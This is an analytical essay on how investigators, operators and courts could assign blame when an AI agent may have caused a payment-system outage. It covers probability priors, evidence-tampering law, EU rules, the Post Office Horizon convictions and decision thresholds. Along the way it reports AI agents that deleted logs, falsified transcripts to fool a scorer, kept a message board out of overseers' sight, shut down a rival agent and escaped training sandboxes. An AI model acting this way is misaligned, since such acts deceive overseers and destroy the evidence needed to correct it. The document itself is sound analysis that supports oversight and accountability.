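Undetected incidents raise the agent's prior only if they make up a larger share of incidents for AI agents than for the other suspects. In the example with invented rates, if the true rate for both models is twice the known rate and the other suspects' rates stay the same, the agent's prior rises from 8% to 14%. But some incidents caused by employees and intruders also go undetected, and if their true rates are twice the known ones too, the agent's prior doesn't change.

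### Fifty copies of one suspect

The prior probability that an agent is guilty shouldn't rise in proportion to the number of copies running, because the copies have the same dispositions. If one would never commit sabotage, the others probably wouldn't either. Suppose the operator had been running 50 copies of the agent that night, all with the same access. Dividing the prior equally among everyone with access would wrongly give the copies 50 of 54 shares, or 93%, and leave the four humans with 7%.

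A better approach is to give the model one share and divide it among the copies. With a 20% share and 50 copies, each copy starts at 0.4%. This is still an approximation, since 50 copies have more chances than one to run into an unusual situation. The second model comes from another developer and should get its own share, though similar training may have given it some of the same tendencies.

Correlation also reduces what past incidents can teach. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth:

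effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two agents, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. About 1,200 agents took part in the July message board. If r were only 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent agents. The real correlation is unknown, but it was probably higher because the agents were copies sharing a message board. Correlation also weakens evidence of good behaviour, so a thousand copies that have run for a year without incident are much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated agents would be.

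Copies that behave alike may not cooperate with each other. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Investigators should not assume that one copy would cover for another, or that 50 copies are all conspiring together.

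### Choosing a figure for the payment agent

Investigators should set the prior before they see the evidence in the case. Suppose a log entry with the agent's credential raises their probability of guilt from 20% to 60%, and they then write down 60% as their prior. If they apply the entry's likelihood ratio of 6 to that figure, they count the entry twice and reach 90%. This mistake is easy to make because people often start to suspect an AI only after seeing something that points to it. One remedy is to ask a colleague who knows who had access, but nothing else about the night, to write down a prior and the reasons for it.

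That colleague should give a range. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent sent the command, and that half of such acts are innocent, would choose a low figure of 5%. Someone who has almost ruled out the administrators and doubts that the agent could have made a mistake might go as high as about a third. The 20% used so far is within this range, but somewhat high for anyone who takes the mistaken drill seriously.

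With a likelihood ratio of 6, a prior between 5% and a third rises to between 24% and 75%, so the investigators need better evidence before they can say even that the agent is more likely guilty than not. With a ratio of 100, it rises to between 84% and 98%, and the choice of prior matters only for decisions that require a very high level of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses, under the name of naked statistical evidence, the separate puzzle of whether a high prior could ever justify a verdict without any evidence about the particular suspect.

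## What courts infer when one party controls the evidence

Investigators who can't agree on a prior and can't find a record beyond the agent's reach may turn to the law. Courts have dealt for three centuries with parties that control the evidence against them. Some of their rules let a court assume the worst about missing evidence, and others force a party to hand evidence over. One English rule has instead protected the owners of computer systems. All of these rules grew out of disputes between people, companies or states, so in the payment case they would mostly apply to the agent's developer and the operator. Investigators could easily mistake a ruling against the developer for a finding about the agent.

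### The missing jewel

In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones and gave back the empty setting. When the boy sued, the goldsmith did not produce the stones. The judge told the jury to value them as stones of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

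This is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because evidence in its control is missing. One justification is that the goldsmith's failure to produce the jewel was itself evidence, since a man holding a poor stone had good reason to show it. The other is that whoever caused the uncertainty should bear the consequences, which explains why the jury had to assume the best possible jewel rather than the most likely one.

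Only the first justification helps investigators work out what happened. Suppose the developer's transcript of the payment agent's night is missing. If the developer would destroy a guilty agent's transcript 30% of the time and lose an innocent agent's 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability of guilt rises from 20% to 43%. But if a program deletes all transcripts after 30 days and nobody had read this one, guilt made the loss no more likely, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. A court might still rule against the developer for letting the program run.

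### Losing electronic records

American federal courts now apply a narrower rule to electronic records in civil cases. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in December 2015, applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve records it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, and the records were lost as a result and cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as telling the jury about the loss. The court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to keep the other side from using them in the lawsuit.

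Allman (2024) explains in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* that several federal appeals courts used to accept negligence as enough to infer that lost evidence was unfavorable. Requiring intent instead makes sense as a matter of evidence, because losing a file through carelessness doesn't show what the person believed was in it.

Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstances, such as when the deletion happened and why some records survived. In one case Allman describes, a construction company waited at least seven months after ordering staff to keep evidence before it tried to preserve mobile phone data. The trial judge could find no convincing explanation except bad faith. In another case, inattention was as likely as intent to explain the loss, so the court found no intent.

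If the agent deleted the logs and the developer did not know, it is unclear whose intent counts. The rule refers to the intent of a party, and an AI model can't be a party to a lawsuit. But a company acts only through people, so courts already have to attribute someone's intent to it. Allman says they use a nuanced version of respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers liable for what employees do at work. When an executive at Plantronics, a headset maker, deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same, the court held that the company had the required intent.

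The agent is a poor match for the executive, though a claimant could argue that it stands in the executive's place. The executive was presumably trying to protect the company, whereas a misaligned agent that deletes logs may be hiding its conduct from the company. American law generally does not attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer when the employee is working against the employer. The agent may also lack the required intent to deprive an opponent of evidence in court. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to falsify their transcripts to fool an automated scorer. And if the payment agent deletes an entry at 02:20, minutes after the outage, the developer may not yet have reason to anticipate a lawsuit.

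It seems better to ask what the people at the developer did. Allman cites a case against the retailer Target, in which the court found intent because the company had not properly instructed the employees who failed to keep the records. A developer that leaves its agent able to delete logs after an outage is usually only careless, so a court could order curative measures but not draw an adverse inference. A developer that knew its agents deleted logs, and left them able to do it because the loss would be convenient, is much closer to intent. Losey argues that the Hugging Face attack has put the whole industry on notice, and that what a company does after one incident can become evidence in the next.

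Before a court infers anything from missing evidence, it has to ask whether another copy exists. Staeves and colleagues point out that outside firms often collect or buy data on how people use AI systems, and may still have it after the developer has deleted its own copy. Such a copy would help the payment investigators far more than an inference about the missing one.

### What sanctions for tampering deter

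Legal scholars have long complained that the law punishes evidence tampering too lightly, and mostly once a lawsuit is under way. In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico (2004) replies that these critics judge the law by how well it uncovers the past, when its main purpose may be to influence how people behave before any dispute arises.

His example is a manufacturer that first chooses between a safe and an unsafe design, and later decides whether to destroy the test results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the results would cost the manufacturer $10 million in court, while destroying them costs $4 million in expected penalties, legal fees and effort, so it destroys them. If stricter enforcement raises that cost to $5 million, the manufacturer will still destroy them, but will be $1 million worse off. Suppose also that manufacturers end up in this position 50% of the time after choosing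 an unsafe design and 10% after choosing a safe one. The stricter enforcement then makes the safe design more attractive by (0.5 − 0.1) × $1 million = $400,000.

A manufacturer that barely gained from destroying test results would instead stop destroying them, and the court would see them. It would now lose in court roughly what it used to spend on concealment, so its total loss would hardly change, and neither would its reason to choose a safe design. Sanchirico concludes that sanctions for tampering improve everyday conduct mainly among people who tamper anyway.

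This also affects how strict enforcement should be. Once destroying the test results would cost the manufacturer more than $10 million, it stops destroying them, and raising the cost further doesn't change its choice of design. Sanchirico therefore thinks the law's middling level of enforcement may be about right if the aim is better conduct. If the aim is to find the truth, he argues, a middling level makes little sense, because each increase in enforcement makes the next one more valuable.

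Sanchirico assumes a "bad person" who weighs costs against benefits, which is a reasonable way to model a company. A developer that faces larger penalties for lost logs has a reason to keep those logs out of its agents' reach and to choose more carefully which agents it deploys. The agent pays no damages. It might respond to the prospect of retraining or shutdown, but the Hugging Face agents were concerned mainly with a scorer, so a change in the rules of civil procedure would have had little effect on them.

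Sanchirico also explains why the law intervenes so late. Long before a lawsuit, a manufacturer can't tell which of its thousands of documents will hurt it, so it gains little by destroying them. As the trial approaches, it can tell, so the law has to step in. This explanation doesn't hold for the payment agent. At 02:15 the agent would be able to identify exactly which log entry mattered and could perhaps delete it with one command, long before any sanction applied.

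Developers can avoid keeping records. Sanchirico found that routine policies for discarding documents largely protected against sanctions. A developer that deletes every transcript after 30 days might lose the only good evidence about an outage without breaking any rule. Preventing this requires a duty to keep records that applies before anything goes wrong.

### Duties to keep and disclose records in the European Union

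The European Union's AI Act creates such a duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the developer and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The article on logging does not require that the system be unable to alter the logs, so a log could satisfy it without being an independent record.

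The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

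An old boating case shows why this restriction matters. According to a law review note by Dropkin (2002), one side's expert examined a damaged boat with a chain saw and a sledgehammer, destroying the area on which his own theory depended, so the other side could no longer inspect it. Retraining a misbehaving model could destroy evidence in the same way, and a responsible developer would want to retrain it first. The Act only requires the developer to inform the authorities, not to get their permission, so investigators should still ask for a copy of the model as it was before retraining.

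Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter of the Act, but it also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

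The payment agent also probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act's infrastructure list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention payments. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't include the restriction on altering the system.

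The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers cases where the records exist but the victim can't see them. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Unlike the American rule, this presumption doesn't depend on proof of intent.

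Knowing what to request may be difficult. Staeves and colleagues list records that could help an investigation, including audit results, test results, monitoring data and versions of a model saved during training, but many of these normally stay inside the company.

The Directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is unclear what happens if the agent has already deleted the logs. A second presumption may help in that case. If the complexity of the technology still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. The same rule applies to the causal link between the defect and the damage. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

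The Directive would help only some of the people harmed in the payment case. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A bank could not use it to recover a day's lost business. Someone whose health suffered because a pharmacy could not take payment might have a claim, if they could prove the connection.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

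Presumptions can also favour whoever owns the computer. For years, the British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, when its Horizon accounting system reported that money was missing. Horizon had faults that produced false shortfalls.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer document as evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. After its repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* criticises the official advice behind the repeal for assuming that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or the operator's own fault. The Post Office had argued for the repeal, and Horizon prosecutions began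 in the year it took effect.

When a crime is rare, even a low error rate can make most of the apparent cases false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 branch managers steal in a given year, and faults in the accounting system create a false shortfall at 1% of branches, or 100. Of the 120 branches with a shortfall, only 17% have a thief. Even if faults affected only one branch in a thousand, a third of the shortfalls would be false. A court that presumes the system is accurate, and hears nothing about its faults, treats all of these shortfalls as real.

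The number of wrongful convictions varies by source. In May 2024, Parliament quashed a whole class of them by law. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) says officials began with 944 records of people in England and Wales who might have been convicted because of Horizon, though 40 records had too little information to trace the conviction. By October 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 cases and found 611 people whose convictions the law had quashed, according to a minister's letter published by the Business and Trade Committee (2026). The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports 64 more under a separate Scottish law by February 2026, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice (2024) had identified 12 by September 2024.

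That makes 687. More than 100 people had already won appeals before the law passed, according to a minister quoted by Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, so the total is close to 800.

People disagree about how much of this to blame on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* accepts that Horizon exposed the presumption's limits, but attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, it also blamed failures of investigation and disclosure, which it called so egregious that prosecuting any of the Horizon cases was "an affront to the conscience of the court", according to the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*.

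The presumption and the non-disclosure each made the other more damaging, because sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of faults that the Post Office had and did not disclose.

Returning to the old, stricter rule might not be enough. Flinders reports that Patricia Owen, who used an earlier Post Office program called Capture, was convicted of theft in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Forensic investigators later found a reasonable likelihood that Capture had caused shortfalls that its users were blamed for. Owen has since died, and her family was still waiting for an appeal ruling when Flinders wrote. If the court quashes her conviction, that would suggest the old rule gave defendants little protection in practice.

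Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on the presumption. That government has since left office, and in September 2026 the official page still listed only a closed call for evidence. No replacement for the presumption appears to have followed. The Ministry of Justice's main worry is that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, even for ordinary text messages. The concern is reasonable, and one possible answer is to treat messages differently from results that software has calculated. Academics from the Probable Futures project think both the presumption and section 69 are outdated, now that courts see evidence from AI systems whose outputs are uncertain.

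The presumption would be especially dangerous for the administrator whose key opened the session at 02:14, because a computer that works perfectly can still record an agent's command under her name. To show this, she would need records from the operator and the developer, both of which might prefer to blame her. A sensible reform would require anyone who relies on a log to first disclose its known faults and which people and AI systems could write to it. That would take much less time than proving that the whole system worked, and it would help courts reject weak claims that a machine did it, like the one that succeeded in the Caffrey case.

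### Proving knowledge from the outside

The most useful legal precedent for deciding what a party knew comes from a dispute between Britain and Albania. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that the British navy had swept and later checked. More than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain made three claims against Albania before the International Court of Justice. The first was that Albania had laid the mines, but Britain offered no evidence for this, and Albania had no navy. The second was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two ships, which left port a few days before the explosions, but the court said that such a grave charge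 required more certainty. The third claim was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them.

The court held that a state's control of its waters neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof onto it. But exclusive control often prevents a victim from obtaining direct proof, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

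Some of that evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards passing ships. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation.

Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was only 500 metres from the shore. To test whether Albanian look-outs would have noticed, the court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of their posts on a moonless night. People at the post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres. The court never found out who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. According to the court's own summary of the case, it held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

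A developer controls its models much as Albania controlled its waters. To show that the developer knew its agent habitually deleted logs, outsiders could stage similar deletions and see whether its monitors raise an alarm. But the argument worked against Albania partly because Albania was known to be watching. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face quoted by Losey, was surprised that the agents' message board went unnoticed inside OpenAI for so long. A developer that hardly watches its agents could truthfully say it didn't know, so a test based only on knowledge would reward it for not looking. The court partly addressed this by saying that a state can't simply claim ignorance and may have to explain what it did to find out.

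The court drew no adverse inference when Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy. A developer that withholds transcripts on security grounds might hope for similar treatment, which is another reason to prefer a clear duty of disclosure.

The precedent is weaker against the agent because it did not have exclusive control of the payment logs. The administrators and perhaps the intruder could also write to them. But the experiment suggests a good way to test what the agent knew. Suppose its transcript shows that, two minutes before the shutdown, it had read an email cancelling the drill. Investigators could give copies of the agent the same transcript, stopping just before the command, and ask whether a drill is planned. If 99 of 100 copies answer that it has been cancelled, it is hard to believe the original agent thought it was taking part in one. The test relies on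 the transcript being genuine and the copies answering honestly, and it would not show who told the agent to act.

### What a ruling against the developer leaves open

The other legal tools help very little in establishing what the agent knew. The test under the Directive is whether a product was defective, and an agent that caused the outage by mistake could be just as defective as one that did it deliberately. Rule 37(e) concerns the company's intent. The AI Act's deadlines apply whatever the agent's motive was.

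This presumption is sensible for compensation, since injured people should not have to prove what a model's reasoning was. But it can mislead an investigation. Suppose a court presumes that the lost transcript would have shown the agent to be at fault, and orders the developer to pay. If an automatic program deleted the transcript, the ruling is not evidence that the agent was at fault. Investigators who treat it as proof may stop looking for the intruder, who would still have the stolen credentials.

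The developer could also be liable even if the agent is innocent. A security flaw in the agent's software might be a defect if it let the intruder in, even though the agent neither chose nor understood what happened. Evidence that the agent acted deliberately would not by itself show that anyone at the developer knew it might do so.

Disclosure is the legal tool most likely to help with both questions, because it can produce the transcript. The transcript might show that the agent had read the cancellation email, and the developer's monitoring records might show that its staff had seen the agent ignore such emails before.

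## How much proof each decision needs

The payment operator has to decide whether to switch the agent back on, possibly years before a court rules on who pays. After the records at both the operator and the bank turned out to be clean, the probability that the agent was guilty was 8.3%. That is far too low to blame the agent, but it may be too high to let it run the payment system again, depending on how much harm would come from restarting a guilty agent or keeping an innocent one switched off.

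### Where a threshold comes from

John Kaplan, an American law professor, set out the reasoning in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Let P be the probability of guilt, S the cost of a wrongful sanction, and R the cost of a wrongful release. A sanction is a mistake only if the suspect is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × S. A release is a mistake only if the suspect is guilty, so its expected cost is P × R. It is better to act when

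P × R > (1 − P) × S

which rearranges to

P > 1 / (1 + R/S)

Suppose keeping the agent off for a week costs the operator $1 million in extra staff, and leaving a guilty agent running carries a 10% chance that week of another outage costing $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million. Keeping a guilty agent running is then 50 times as costly as a needless suspension, so the operator should suspend the agent if the probability of guilt is above 1/51, or about 2%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, R/S is 0.1 and a court should convict if the probability is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. At 8.3%, the operator should keep the agent suspended, but saying that the agent is guilty would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

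The 2% threshold assumes that the operator can only suspend the agent or run it exactly as before. If a human had to approve every shutdown command, the chance of another outage might fall from 10% to 2%. The expected loss would fall to $10 million and the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9%. The operator could then narrowly justify switching the agent back on at 8.3%. Adding safeguards may therefore end a suspension sooner than gathering better evidence.

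When deciding whether to suspend an agent, the operator should use the probability that it sent the command for any reason, including by mistake, which is higher than the probability that it is guilty. An agent that shut the system down because it misunderstood a drill isn't guilty in the sense used here, but it could do the same thing again.

People have objected to applying Kaplan's rule to trials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of lecture notes on his article, raises the possibility that a juror should aim at the truth rather than the best consequences. But a juror who cares only about the truth still has to decide how much doubt is too much. *Should you vote for a conviction?* (2011) points out that the model requires jurors to measure their own repugnance at acquitting a guilty person, a feeling that varies with the crime and with how likely the culprit is to repeat it.

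If acquitting a guilty mass killer seemed as bad as convicting an innocent person, the threshold for conviction would fall to 50%. People accused of the worst crimes would then get the least protection, which is an uncomfortable result. The same reasoning is much easier to accept for software, because suspending an agent doesn't send anyone to prison. It seems sensible to let the danger of another attack lower the threshold for preventive steps, but not for punishment.

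The law professor Laurence Tribe objected in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) to a legal system openly stating how much risk of convicting the innocent it accepts. His objection may be a good reason for judges not to give juries a number, but it doesn't apply to an operator. If an operator writes down how it weighs the harm of acting on a false accusation against the harm of failing to act on a true one, as a ratio, other people can challenge it.

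### From saving a log to retaliating against a state

The table applies the formula to six decisions. The cost ratios are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own.

| Decision | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Cost of wrongly holding back | R/S and threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Storage and staff time | The only copy of a transcript may be lost | 1,000, or 0.1% | Access to the affected system |
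| Suspend the agent | Staff have to do its work | Another outage | 50, or 2% | Access, and no independent record that clears it |
| Restrict its copies elsewhere | Many customers lose some functions | The same act at another company | 20, or 5% | Signs that the model, and not only this copy's situation, led to the act |
| Hold the developer liable | An innocent company pays | Victims go without compensation and carelessness continues | 1, or 50% | A defect or careless practice, and its link to the harm |
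| Prosecute a person | An innocent person may go to prison | A culprit goes free | 0.1, or 91% to convict | Records that tie the person, and not just her account, to the act |
| Retaliate against a state | Conflict with a country that did nothing | The attacker pays no price and may strike again | 0.01, or 99% | Independent sources under separate control, including evidence of who gave the order |

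Investigators should preserve evidence before they suspect anyone in particular, because storing extra transcripts costs almost nothing and deleted ones can't be recovered. They should save records from all five parties. If they save only the agent's, they may later have nothing to check the administrators against.

Many measures fall between suspending an agent and ignoring the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions accepting a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, and giving a company's safety team more staff and computing power after an incident. In the design Sardianos and colleagues propose, warning signs in the live record can hold an action until a human co-signs it. The signs "do not adjudicate; they gate", so a weak indicator can delay an action but can't establish blame.

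Whether to restrict other copies of the agent depends on whether they would behave the same way, since they had no involvement with the payment system. If fresh copies repeat the shutdown in replays, that would support restricting all of them. The case for restricting the others is much weaker if the shutdown happened only because somebody had given the original copy an unusual instruction.

The developer's row covers compensation claims, in which courts treat the two errors as roughly equal. Publicly accusing the developer of knowingly deploying a dangerous agent is a more serious charge and should need more proof. A European proposal would have made compensation easier to get by presuming, in some cases, that a fault had caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission withdrew it.

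Sardianos and colleagues expect evidence from a single witness to be the most common kind, and warn that using it to name a person or company leads to "high-confidence misattributions". The same evidence is good enough to support advice on repairs. This distinction is sensible because the operator can fix a weak password without knowing who used it.

A charge with several parts can still be more likely false than true when each part is more likely true than false. To call the payment agent guilty, investigators must show that it performed the act, did so on its own initiative, and knew the act was unwanted. If each part is 70% likely and the three are independent, the probability that all three are true is 34%. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, list this "difficulty about conjunction" among the main problems with expressing legal standards as probabilities.

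The problem is worse for an accusation against a state. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that the intruder sent the command, 90% sure that, if so, the intruder was working for a particular government, and 90% sure that, if both are true, the government ordered the attack. The probability that the government ordered it is then 73%. To reach 99%, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step.

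A mistaken retaliation could start a war and would leave the real attacker free. In the RAND exercise, blaming China and blaming a rogue AI agent called for incompatible responses. It took about a month to expose the forged clue in Olympic Destroyer, so a government that retaliated in the first weeks might have hit the country the attackers wanted it to blame. A government can harden its own networks without knowing who is responsible, and should usually do so immediately while it waits for better evidence.

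### Moving the burden to the developer

A 2% threshold for suspension already puts most of the burden of proof on the developer, since the agent stays off unless the operator is at least 98% sure that it is innocent. Some people want a similar rule to apply before any harm occurs, requiring a developer to show that its system is acceptably safe before continuing.

Such a showing is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them.

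In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026) had set out the company's request for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

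OpenAI had already begun to treat a lack of evidence that a model was safe as a reason to wait in its own decisions. After the attack on Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

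The best argument for moving the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer can produce the evidence most easily. It has the model and the training data, and it can decide in advance which records to keep. The payment operator can only work with what the developer chose to save. If uncertainty counts in favour of continuing, the developer has little reason to reduce it.

However, a low threshold produces many false alarms. When the chance of guilt is exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 suspensions are needless. That is worth it if leaving a guilty agent running would do 50 times as much harm as a suspension, but the harm from needless suspensions adds up. Suppose a thousand companies each use an agent that triggers one false alarm a year, and clearing the agent takes a week. About 19 of the companies would be without their agent at any given time. If some of those agents help to run hospitals,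 the suspensions could cause serious harm.

False alarms also take up investigators' time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that forensic work on models is labour-intensive, so a large number of false positives would make it infeasible. The paper describes ten alarming acts with benign explanations, which suggest that false positives could be that numerous.

A low threshold of proof makes sense for pausing an AI training run, because a needless pause wastes only some time and computing power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend an alert system that can contact a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. The same alert shouldn't automatically halt a national payment system, because a needless halt would be much more expensive.

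The developer's other complaint, that nobody can prove a negative, is only partly right. A developer may well be able to show that an agent was idle on a particular night and had left no scripts behind, but showing that a model would never sabotage anything is far harder. After n nights without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent's nightly incident rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take 300,000 clean nights, or more than 800 years for one agent. Running many copies at once would be faster, but the calculation assumes independent trials, and copies of one model are far from independent. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed every incident.

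AI safety researchers broadly accept this limit. In its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic thought it probably infeasible to guarantee a system's real-world safety mathematically, and hoped at best to bound the probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that regulators will also need enough capacity to review the arguments. The science does not seem to have caught up since. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of verifying safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

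Outside assessors have started testing some negative claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four groups in November 2026. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests elicit it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because a record with no detected attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would miss most attempts.

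Even a good argument for containment can fail a practical test. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that after OpenAI cut its training off from the internet, the company's own test agents still found ways out of the virtual machines that held them. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. This is a good reason to let hostile testers examine a safety case before anyone relies on it.

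It therefore seems best to make developers prove things they can prove. A developer can show where its transcripts are stored, which systems can write to them, and how many planted incidents its monitors catch. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend storage that nobody can overwrite. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use of a model, so they would not help with an agent that already runs a payment system.

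The developer should bear this burden when it asks for permission to keep its model running, but it shouldn't have to prove its innocence to avoid blame. Even in the Corfu Channel case, where the evidence lay in Albania's waters, the court left the burden of proof on Britain.

### What a threshold rewards

So far, the thresholds have treated the evidence as fixed. But people who know the threshold can change what evidence investigators find.

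A low threshold makes framing easier. Suppose a rival developer's model starts with only a 0.5% chance of being responsible for the outage. A forged trace that investigators consider four times as likely if the model is guilty would raise this to 2%, enough for a suspension. That would satisfy a competitor who only wants the model switched off for a month. A competitor who wants a court to blame the model would need to forge evidence that investigators consider about 2,000 times as likely if it is guilty, because a conviction requires a probability of 91%.

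If investigators allow for somebody having planted the trace, and its ratio falls to 2.7 as it did for the administrator, the rival's probability of guilt rises only to 1.3% and the model stays on. They could also suspend every system that could have planted the trace, along with the one it points to. An agent would then gain less by framing another, though an outsider who didn't mind losing access would still gain. Keeping suspensions short and confidential would also make framing less rewarding.

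A high threshold of proof for blame rewards developers whose agents conceal evidence. If an agent would successfully hide its traces nine times out of ten, the probability that it is guilty is still 18.5% after a clean log. A developer that faces consequences only when that probability reaches 91% has little to fear from such an agent, and may prefer logs that are easy to lose. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but more innocent developers would be blamed. It would be better to have a separate penalty for failing to keep independent records, which would apply whether or not the agent turns out to be guilty.

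In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) builds a general theory on effects like these. He asks how strong evidence should have to be to maximise social welfare. Demanding less evidence deters more harmful conduct, but also discourages, or "chills", useful conduct by people who fear a court will wrongly hold them liable.

Suppose a court would fine a developer $100 million, and that under a strict standard of proof, 40% of careless developers and 2% of careful ones would end up paying. Under a looser standard, those shares would rise to 60% and 10%.

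| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for a careless developer | $40 million | $60 million |
| Expected fine for a careful developer | $2 million | $10 million |
| Gain from being careful | $38 million | $50 million |

The looser standard increases developers' financial incentive to be careful by $12 million. But a careful developer whose agent would earn $5 million in profit will no longer offer it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many developers become more careful, how many useful agents disappear, and how much harm and benefit is at stake. We can't work out any of these from the probability that a particular defendant was careless, which is why Kaplow finds that the best standard has little to do with the balance of probabilities.

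Familiar standards of proof can also stop working once they have deterred most carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and a type of evidence turns up against 60% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. A developer accused on this evidence is 86% likely to be careless. If deterrence then cuts the careless share to 5%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 24%. A court using the balance of probabilities would stop finding anyone liable on this evidence, and developers could go back to being careless.

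The best standard also depends on how a case comes to light. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) finds important differences between monitoring for harmful acts, investigating after a known harm, and auditing acts at random. The payment inquiry is an investigation, while OpenAI's alerts are closer to monitoring, so a threshold that works well for one might be wrong for the other.

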